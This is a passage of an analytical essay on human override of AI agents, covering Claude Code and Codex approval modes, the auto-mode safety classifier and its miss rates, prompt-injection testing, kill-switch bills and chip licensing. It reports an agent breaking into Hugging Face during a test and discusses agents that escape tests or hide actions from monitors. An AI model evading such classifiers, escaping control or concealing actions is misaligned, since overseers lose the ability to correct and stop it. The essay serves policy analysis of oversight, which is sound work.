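Users can combine most of these modes with a sandbox, which is a separate control. The operating system then limits which files any command from the model can change and which sites it can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox if a person approves it or a rule allows it. A strict setting turns off these retries.

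Auto mode is the unusual one, since it keeps the approval gate but replaces the approver. An action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder go ahead without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. In the original design the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A persuasive agent therefore can't argue its case, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.
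4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But the gate relies on a language model, so Anderson's panel would not have accepted it as a reference monitor.

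Anthropic put the worst actions in a category called "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve. The category includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and organisations can add other actions. A user can't change the result by insisting in the conversation, but can still leave auto mode with a keystroke or run the command personally. A hard deny therefore constrains the agent much more than it constrains the user.

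The classifier also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, until the user lifts it. This could have helped SaaStr during its code freeze. But the instruction may be lost in a long conversation, because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check and long conversations get shortened. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who wants a firm guarantee.

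Bypass mode removes the classifier and most of the prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments such as containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. A few prompts remain, including one for a command that would delete the user's home folder. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn off that prompt too by setting a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

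### When approval returns to a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the pending action. These two thresholds are among the few parts of the arrangement that users can't change. In a run with no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working on the rest.

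A session also starts in Manual if auto mode isn't available, for example because an administrator has turned it off or the chosen model doesn't support it. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the system blocks the action by default. That is sensible for code, but the same default would leave the hospital breaker closed while the wire is still on the road.

Claude Code has a special rule for commands that delete a critical folder. In auto and bypass modes, it normally asks the user in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. At level 6 on Parasuraman's scale, the machine does the opposite and goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses such commands without asking until the user sends a new message.

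### The same choices in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do: read only, write within the current project, or have full access to the machine. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under "untrusted", it asks before any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely in the sandbox and asks before leaving it. Under "never", it doesn't ask, but the sandbox can stay on, so a user who is tired of prompts can turn them off without giving the agent full access to the machine.

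Users answer the requests by default, but they can also have a second agent do it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox doesn't get larger. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again.

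The nearest equivalents in the two products are these:

| Who approves | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual | Ask for approval |
| A second model | Auto | Approve for me (Auto-review) |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Full access |

The modes in the first row match only roughly, because Manual mode prompts before most edits and commands, whereas Codex lets routine work inside the project go ahead. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which now includes Codex, users must enable the other two modes in settings before they appear in the menu.

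OpenAI argues for the second row on the grounds that constant interruption is itself dangerous, because frustrated users switch to full access. It reported that in a sample of 720 actions that would each have interrupted someone, the reviewer rejected seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped for the user in the other three. These figures measure how many interruptions the reviewer saved, but they don't establish that it was right to approve the other 713 actions.

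### The new default of August 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, manual approval was still the default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described as "purposefully conservative". On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

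Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, at first had to opt in to auto mode. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the starting mode on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their plan.

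Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was that auto mode lets the agent work for hours without anybody watching. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). Adopters may have been more productive to begin with, so auto mode may not account for the whole increase.

The other reason was safety. People approve nearly every prompt, and in a test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users picked their own modes and may have used them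 for different work, and because another model graded the harm.

A commissioned test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files is limited evidence for the value of auto mode's classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% in bypass mode, which doesn't use the classifier.

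On this evidence, auto mode is probably safer than the inattentive clicking it replaced. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the hospital breaker is a very clear example of that.

The change also exposes a weakness of defaults. If a firm adopted Claude Code in the spring because it asked before running commands, and never touched its settings, the human approver had been replaced by the autumn. Claude Code showed a notice, but nobody at the firm had to make a decision for this to happen.

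### What users did with the switch

The main objection to adjustable approval is that people will turn it off, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own announcement. In June 2026, while Manual was still the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Among active users of the terminal version, 49.5% had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

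The last figure is the most worrying. Only 5% of users had explicitly allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent in practice, since an agent allowed to run any Python script can use one to delete a folder. So nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the approval requirement, possibly without realising it.

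The other two figures are harder to interpret. Some of the bypass sessions will have been in containers, where Anthropic recommends that mode, and clicking "don't ask again" on a harmless test command isn't reckless. Programmers can also undo many mistakes by restoring a saved version of their work, which dispatchers can't do, so dispatchers might well be more careful. Still, a great many of these users took steps to weaken a human override that they had by default.

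Supporters of adjustable approval can answer that the prompts were badly designed. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of prompts and moving towards bypassing the checks altogether. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that people wrote for convenience. This restores some of the control they had given away, but gives it to a classifier, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode that uses them. The June figures are too early to show whether the new default has drawn people away from bypass mode.

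### Settings that users cannot change

A stronger answer is that someone other than the user can control the setting. Companies can distribute managed settings, which individual employees can't overrule. A Claude Code administrator can use them to choose everyone's starting mode, although people can still switch to another. The administrator can also remove auto mode, bypass mode or both from the choices. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode. Since an update in the summer, a session already running in auto mode is switched out of it when the administrator's ban arrives. In earlier versions, it stayed in auto mode until the session ended.

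Codex has a similar requirements file, which can restrict the sandbox modes and the choice of reviewer. OpenAI uses it on its own staff, allowing them the read-only and project-only sandboxes but not full access.

Anthropic has also made these settings harder to tamper with. At the end of October 2026, it changed Claude Code to refuse a stored copy of an organisation's settings if the copy fails verification, and to ask before the agent's file tools edit that copy.

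A pinned setting lies between a user's preference and a structural override. It can still be changed, but only by someone in another department. If the approval rule for the hospital breaker were a managed setting, a shift manager who wanted it gone at three in the morning would have to ring whoever was on call in IT. The call might take ten minutes, but it would give a second person the chance to say no and would probably leave a record. If the gate were broken, the same call would get it fixed before the storm was over, whereas an outside supplier couldn't promise a new signed build in that time. For a company whose risks change from week to week, this is a better argument for a setting than convenience.

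An approval setting controlled by an administrator works only if the administrator is a different person from the operator and under different pressure. At a small power network company, the shift manager may have both passwords. At a large one, a director who wants power restored quickly can give orders to both IT and the control room.

The supplier can also change what a pinned setting covers. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles "mods", extensions that the agent can write for itself. In auto and bypass modes, mods now turn on without an approval prompt, even where an administrator has pinned the settings that keep commands inside the sandbox or limit them to approved sites. Deny rules and organisation policy still apply to the actions a mod takes. But an administrator who had changed nothing lost one prompt, and could have kept the prompt only by holding back the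 update, along with any security fixes it contained.

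## The case for a stop held outside the operating organisation

A director who can give orders to both IT and the control room can remove any safeguard that the company controls. Some people therefore argue that an override is safe from the operator only if an outside party also holds one, such as the supplier that runs the model, a regulator or the chip maker.

Outsiders are badly placed to approve individual actions. A civil servant two hundred miles away can't judge whether breaker 14 should open tonight, and would need longer than the dispatcher to find out. It is more useful for an outsider to hold a stop, although shutting the agent down doesn't undo what it has already done. If the network company disables the dispatcher's approval, the supplier or regulator can shut the agent down, and the director knows this before giving the order. The outsider must learn of the change, through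 an inspection, a whistleblower or an attestation (a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running).

### Who can stop what

In November 2026 Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches*, a short guide to the options for lawmakers. They describe stops at several levels, from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software through which it acts. At each level some organisation, which they call the "intervention owner", has the technical means to carry out a shutdown. It need not be the company that developed or owns the technology.

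Suppose the network company's agent uses a supplier's model in a rented data centre. Its options might be roughly these:

| Level | Who could probably act | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip that runs the model |
| Data centre | Its owner, or whoever supplies its electricity | Switch off one rack | Cut power to the building |
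| Network | An internet provider | Block the agent's address | Disconnect a large block of addresses |
| Model access | The model's supplier | Suspend the network company's account | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Agent software | The software's maker, or the network company | Cancel the agent's login to the switching system | Disable the software everywhere |

Each level has narrow and broad stops, and the broader ones tend to do more collateral damage. If forty network companies use the same model, suspending one company's account leaves the other thirty-nine unaffected, while withdrawing the model stops all forty agents and cuts off any hospital or water company that relies on it. The electricity supplier in the second row might be the network company itself, which could then stop its own agent by cutting power to the building, but everyone else in the building would lose power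 too.

Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that the kind of stop needed depends on the incident. A supplier can stop a malicious customer by blocking an address or an account. An agent that has escaped its test environment without the supplier noticing may be running on machines the supplier doesn't control, so stopping it could take broad measures by several organisations. Whoever orders the stop needs to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

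In an emergency, a regulator who hears that someone's agent is opening breakers may not know whether the cause is the model, a faulty sensor or a thief with the agent's password. Suspending the model would not stop the thief. Cancelling the credentials might work in all three cases, and some firms already sell this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one product, Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach its goals. Its maker promises that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the customer buys and runs such a product, so on its own it does not restrain the customer.

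### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

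The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US market prices for cloud computing. A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

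Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The detailed rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law. In writing them, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Such disruption would matter to the network company, whose agent might be halfway through a switching plan when the order arrived.

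An emergency order requires a "covered incident", and there are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
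- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the emergency power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that an incident *has occurred*, so the power doesn't reach a dangerous system that has not yet misbehaved. It is also wider, because only one of the four kinds of incident involves any harm. An agent that concealed a single failed command from its monitor would seem to qualify, as would one that disobeyed its operator in a control room without hurting anybody.

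The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving the order, but neither can veto it. The action ordered must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

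Breaking the Act's rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is more than fourteen times its average daily revenue from the system. A company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue from its system takes in about $20 million a day, so a much larger one could afford to defy an order for a while. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

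A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

### What the Act would leave out

Homeland Security could order a shutdown, inspect and impose fines, but the model's supplier would have to carry out the shutdown. The network company would still face an outside stop, because the supplier could cut it off even if its director objected. The supplier itself would be bound only by a legal duty, which works as long as it obeys the law.

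The Act also protects the ability to shut an agent down, but not the requirement that its actions be approved. Suppose the shift manager switches off the approval requirement and the agent then opens the hospital's breaker, as its new settings allow. The agent hasn't hidden anything or disobeyed anyone. This is probably not a covered incident unless ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million, and even then a lawyer could argue that the operator intended the result.

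Models whose weights anyone can download leave another gap. If the network company runs such a model on its own computers, no supplier can suspend its account. The company also has no duty to keep a shutdown capability, because it isn't offering the model to anyone else. The Secretary must consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, but changing the definitions can't remove the copies that thousands of people already have.

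The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that one of the models involved was unreleased. A prosecutor could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that a test stops being controlled when it reaches another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it's unclear whether the exclusion would still apply.

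At the end of November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. If the bill expires, the idea will still have a well-placed sponsor next year, because House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. A Senate bill and a House bill from Representative Kean also propose AI kill switches.

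### California and Britain

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order that directs the state to advance a kill switch for the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The order tells state agencies to draft new rules and revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but it doesn't itself require anyone to build a kill switch. Five days later, Newsom named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. They are considering proposals that include independent verifiers working inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff that the companies would have to develop (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026).

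Congress could limit what California does with these recommendations. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might rule out the verifiers, though a duty to keep a shutoff doesn't clearly fall into any of those categories. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a bill that stopped them.

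Britain's House of Commons debated a more forceful proposal in June 2026. This amendment to a cybersecurity bill, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure would count as a catastrophic risk, even if nobody had died.

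This amendment dealt with practical matters that the American bill mostly leaves to regulations. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. They couldn't have reopened without reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. If a data centre broke these rules, officials could have gone in and switched systems off, so the state would have had a stop that didn't depend on the operator's cooperation.

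The UK government opposes the idea. On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", and a spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the BBC's report, also quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

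Both are right about a dangerous model in another country. They are less convincing about an agent that operates British equipment from a British data centre, because shutting down the data centre would stop the agent wherever its model came from. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, seems to take a similar view. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, but still lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements.

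### When the supplier keeps control

A supplier can hold a stop over its customers without a new law. A dispute with the US Department of Defense tested this in early 2026, when Anthropic relied on terms in its contract to refuse to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the terms removed. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which can make a firm lose its government business. By early April a federal judge had temporarily blocked the designation.

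OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the end of February. It also set limits in the contract, and claimed the design of the deployment would help enforce them. Its models would run only in the cloud, under safety systems operated by OpenAI, and the military would not get copies to install on equipment in the field.

Contract terms and control over the running model are different kinds of override. A contract term gives the supplier a right to object, but the supplier has to find out about a breach and then persuade the customer or a court. A supplier that runs the model can refuse a request as it arrives and suspend the account if necessary. Had Anthropic handed over a copy of its model and relied on the contract alone, it would have had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

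Running the model in the cloud is a limited safeguard. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use the model, but one with a working link could still receive targets from a data centre. The supplier's software also has to identify the purpose of each request. A request to find patterns in phone records may look much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American citizens, and on a classified network few of the supplier's staff may be able to investigate it.

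The dispute also showed how a powerful customer can push back. A government that can threaten a supplier's business over a contract clause can make the same threat over a safety filter. Wei and Shu, who want the state to own the constraints on military AI, would regard this as the elected government defending its authority against a private company. It can also be seen as an operator trying to remove an override held by someone else. Which description is better depends on one's view of the limits and of who should set them, not on the architecture.

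The network company would face a smaller version of this. If its agent runs on a supplier's cloud, the supplier could suspend the agent for breaching safety rules, but also over an unpaid invoice or by mistake. A sensible buyer would want the contract to list the grounds for suspension and require the agent to hand over to the dispatcher at a safe point instead of stopping between two steps.

### Licences for chips

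Chip makers could hold a stop that works on both suppliers and operators, because nobody can run a large model without chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating licence". The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposes the idea, explains that data centres would have to renew their licence keys periodically to keep the chips unlocked. RAND, another research organisation, made a similar proposal, called offline licensing.

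HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a version in which a small extra processor on the chip holds the licence and a regulator renews it. A chip might also disable itself if somebody tampered with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls governments could apply at data centres. That paper is about halting dangerous AI development altogether, a much larger aim than stopping one agent.

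A licensed chip stops unless someone renews its permission, whereas a system with an ordinary kill switch runs until someone stops it. Licensing applies the principle of denying by default to a whole industry's computers.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop the chips. If licences last 30 days and expire at different times, a regulator that stops renewing them will wait 15 days on average for a chip to stop, and a month for the last one. That could restrain a company that ignores the law for months, but it is too slow to help on the night of the storm. One-hour licences would reduce the average wait to half an hour, but any licensing service outage of more than an hour would stop every chip that depended on it, including the ones helping to run the hospital.

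Axios reports that versions of the on-chip mechanism already exist, but CNAS thinks companies would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips include it, since otherwise a buyer who disliked the licence could look for chips without the mechanism.

Congress has so far considered a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, it would require export-controlled AI chips to be able to verify their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. Location verification alone would not stop a chip from working in the wrong country. Opponents worry that it would make a remote off switch easier to add later, which is plausible, but adding one would be a separate decision.

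### The case against a built-in stop

In August 2025, David Reber Jr., chief security officer of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access) and should not have them. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia to answer suspicions about backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and some American politicians wanted tracking built into its products. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese and American customers, but Reber's argument doesn't depend on that motive.

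Reber's main point was that an attacker can use whatever the authorities can use. A secret signal that turns off a chip will work for anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the mechanism. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that would have let officials recover the keys to private conversations. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Hardware flaws can also be much harder to repair than software flaws, because the owner may have to replace the chip.

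For a power network this is a serious objection. An enemy who wanted to disrupt a country during a storm might now have to break into forty network companies, but would need to break into only one place if all forty companies' agents relied on chips with the same off switch. The companies could prepare for a shutdown by keeping dispatchers in practice, but they bought agents partly to employ fewer dispatchers.

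A shared control can also go wrong without an attacker. A licensing server can fail, an official can enter the wrong account number, and a supplier can misread an ordinary burst of switching as an attack. Any of these failures can affect every company that depends on the control, whereas with separate controls it would affect only one. The companies may not know that they share a control.

The hardest objection to answer concerns political power. A government that could switch off any data centre could shut down a newspaper's computers, a rival party's campaign or a hostile region's public services, and the threat alone might be enough. Other countries would have reason to avoid chips that Washington could disable. HotHardware raises the possibility that reactionary regimes would shut down projects they disliked, and no chip design can ensure that only good governments hold the licence. The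 supply-chain dispute suggests that this worry isn't confined to dictatorships.

Reber accepted remote locking on phones because it is an optional feature that the owner controls. That works for a stolen phone, but it doesn't help when the owner is the danger. If a network company could turn off the regulator's access, the stop would again depend on a setting that the company's own director can change. So the two sides disagree about whether any outsider is trustworthy enough to hold a power that the owner can't refuse.

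### Narrow switches, shared keys and courts

The best reply from supporters of an outside stop is to make it narrow. A regulator that can only cancel one agent's credentials at one company can't black out a country or silence a newspaper. The American bill and Feldgoise and colleagues both favour measures in proportion to the incident. Even the Center for Data Innovation thought one chip-level idea, which RAND called a fixed set, "significantly less controversial" than licensing. It would limit how many chips a buyer could join together, so that nobody could turn a shipment of games consoles into a supercomputer, but it couldn't be used to switch a chip off.

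Narrow stops may fail when the problem is widespread. If an agent has copied itself to machines in ten countries, cancelling one login achieves little. Governments would then want a broad stop available too, and the objections to it would apply again.

Another reply is to share control, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised for other important mechanisms. Suppose three organisations each hold a key to the stop, and any two can use it together. If each has a 1% chance of misusing its key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%. If each has a 95% chance of being reachable in an emergency, at least two will be available more than 99% of the time. Requiring all three keys would make misuse rarer, but the stop would be unusable in about one emergency in seven because at least one organisation couldn't be reached.

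These figures depend heavily on the parties being independent. A regulator and a state-owned data centre may both answer to the same minister, and a supplier that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse the government. The arrangement is more reassuring if one key belongs to someone the government can't easily dismiss, such as a judge, and if the parties would notice each other's attempts. It also works better for a broad stop that needs deliberation than for an emergency that leaves five minutes to find two people.

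Courts and legislatures can also restrain whoever holds the stop. Under the American bill, a company can challenge an order in a federal appeals court, and Congress gets a report on every order. The British amendment would have required a minister to report to Parliament within seven days and to seek a debate. If officials had closed a site or switched off a system themselves, the High Court could have cancelled the measure or ordered compensation. The American bill has no provision for compensation, so a supplier might win its case against a mistaken order and still not recover the week's business it lost.

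Reviewing a stop afterwards doesn't undo its effects. If an order keeps a newspaper's website down until the day after an election, voters can't read the site before they vote, whatever a judge later decides. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making emergency orders lapse after two or three days unless a court extended them, so the government would have to go to court. The American bill instead keeps an order in force until the Secretary withdraws it or a court intervenes, and it treats silence from the Secretary as a refusal.

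For the hospital's breaker, a narrow stop held by the supplier or an energy regulator seems worth having if it cancels the agent's access and hands the network to the dispatchers. It would give the director a reason to leave the approval gate alone, and a mistaken stop would leave one company without its agent for a night. A chip licence would add little protection for this breaker and would create a new way to turn off many others. Even with the narrow stop, though, a regulator two hundred miles away could mistakenly stop the agent on a night when it is right about the wire, removing the quickest way to make the road safe.

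## The case for giving the final say to whoever is more reliable

Human authority over the agent could hurt someone in ways other than a regulator's mistaken stop. The dispatcher could misread the screen and refuse to open the breaker, or spend five minutes on a decision the agent had got right in a second. The arguments so far mostly assume that the person should win when a person and a machine disagree. Some engineers and military writers think this is a mistake wherever people are slower or more often wrong. They would give the final say to whichever does the task better, because the harder it is to remove an override held by the worse decision-maker, the more harm it does.

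Aviation is the best-documented test of this idea. Airliners have had computers that can block a pilot's command since the 1980s, and investigators publish detailed reports when something goes wrong.

### Hard and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block the pilot's commands. Airbus (2023) dates its full set of limits on those commands to the A320 in 1988, and has made them standard on every aircraft programme since.

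How much the computers can refuse depends on how well they are working. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes three sets of rules, called control laws, on the Airbus A330:

| Control law | When it applies | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The relevant systems are working | Manoeuvre freely within limits on speed, pitch, bank, load and angle of attack, but not beyond them |
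| Alternate | Certain systems have failed | Exceed some of the limits, while others work differently |
| Direct | More systems have failed | Exceed all of them, because the control surfaces simply follow the stick |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

Airbus's flight controls already follow a version of the reliability rule. The computers have the final say while their equipment works, and the pilot regains it as the equipment fails. But according to FlightDeckFriend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, the crew can't select direct law themselves, so they have to rely on the system to detect its own failure.

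Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, have soft limits instead. According to Airways, the pilot feels resistance and gets visual and spoken warnings as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe range, but in an emergency can push through the resistance and take the aircraft beyond its design limits.

Many pilots preferred Boeing's approach. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who ran aircraft evaluation for an American pilots' union, objected to the Airbus limit of 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal gravity. He accepted that a harder pull might damage the aircraft, but argued that hitting a mountain would be worse. Aviation Today (1999) reports that pilots who agreed cited the 1985 case of a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to save it after it went out of control over the Pacific.

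Hard limits let a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back without judging how much the aircraft can take. Airbus (2023) describes the aim as getting the best performance from the aircraft with less risk of losing control or overstressing it, and says it has made more protections available in alternate law since 2020. Which design is safer depends on whether pilots more often need 3 g to avoid a mountain or pull 3 g by mistake, and a few dramatic rescues aren't enough evidence to tell.

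### Taking over at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a much narrower job. It compares the jet's path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is on course to crash, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

Flying an undamaged jet into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22s.

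Some of these pilots had passed out from the force of their own manoeuvres, so a system that proposed a recovery and waited for their approval could not have helped them. Popular Science describes two who passed out over a training range in Nevada, came round while the system was pulling up, and then helped to recover the aircraft.

The reliability argument is unusually strong here. The system only has to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground, and it acts so late that a pilot in full control would normally have pulled up already. A false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an abrupt climb, while failing to act can be fatal. A conscious pilot also keeps the final say, so nobody has to decide that the machine is better at flying in general. The network company's nearest equivalent is the protective relay.

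### Acting on false data

Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008, with 303 passengers, when one of the A330's three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. The captain stopped trusting the fluctuating displays and flew by the steady ones.

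The flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings too. If one of the two main readings differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost any fault, but not for repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. About two minutes after the trouble began, such spikes falsely indicated that the wing was close to stalling, and the computers pushed the nose down.

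The captain pulled back on the stick immediately. According to the ATSB, the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. The same thing happened again less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 people seriously, mostly because the first dive threw them against the ceiling. Seconds into the second dive, the flight control system switched to alternate law, which turned off its high angle-of-attack protection, and it stayed there until the captain landed safely.

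For those few seconds, the less reliable party had the final say. The captain had identified the bad data by comparing displays, but the computers acted on it. A rule that favours the more reliable party needs a way to tell which one that is when they disagree, and on Flight 72 this depended on the filter that had just failed.

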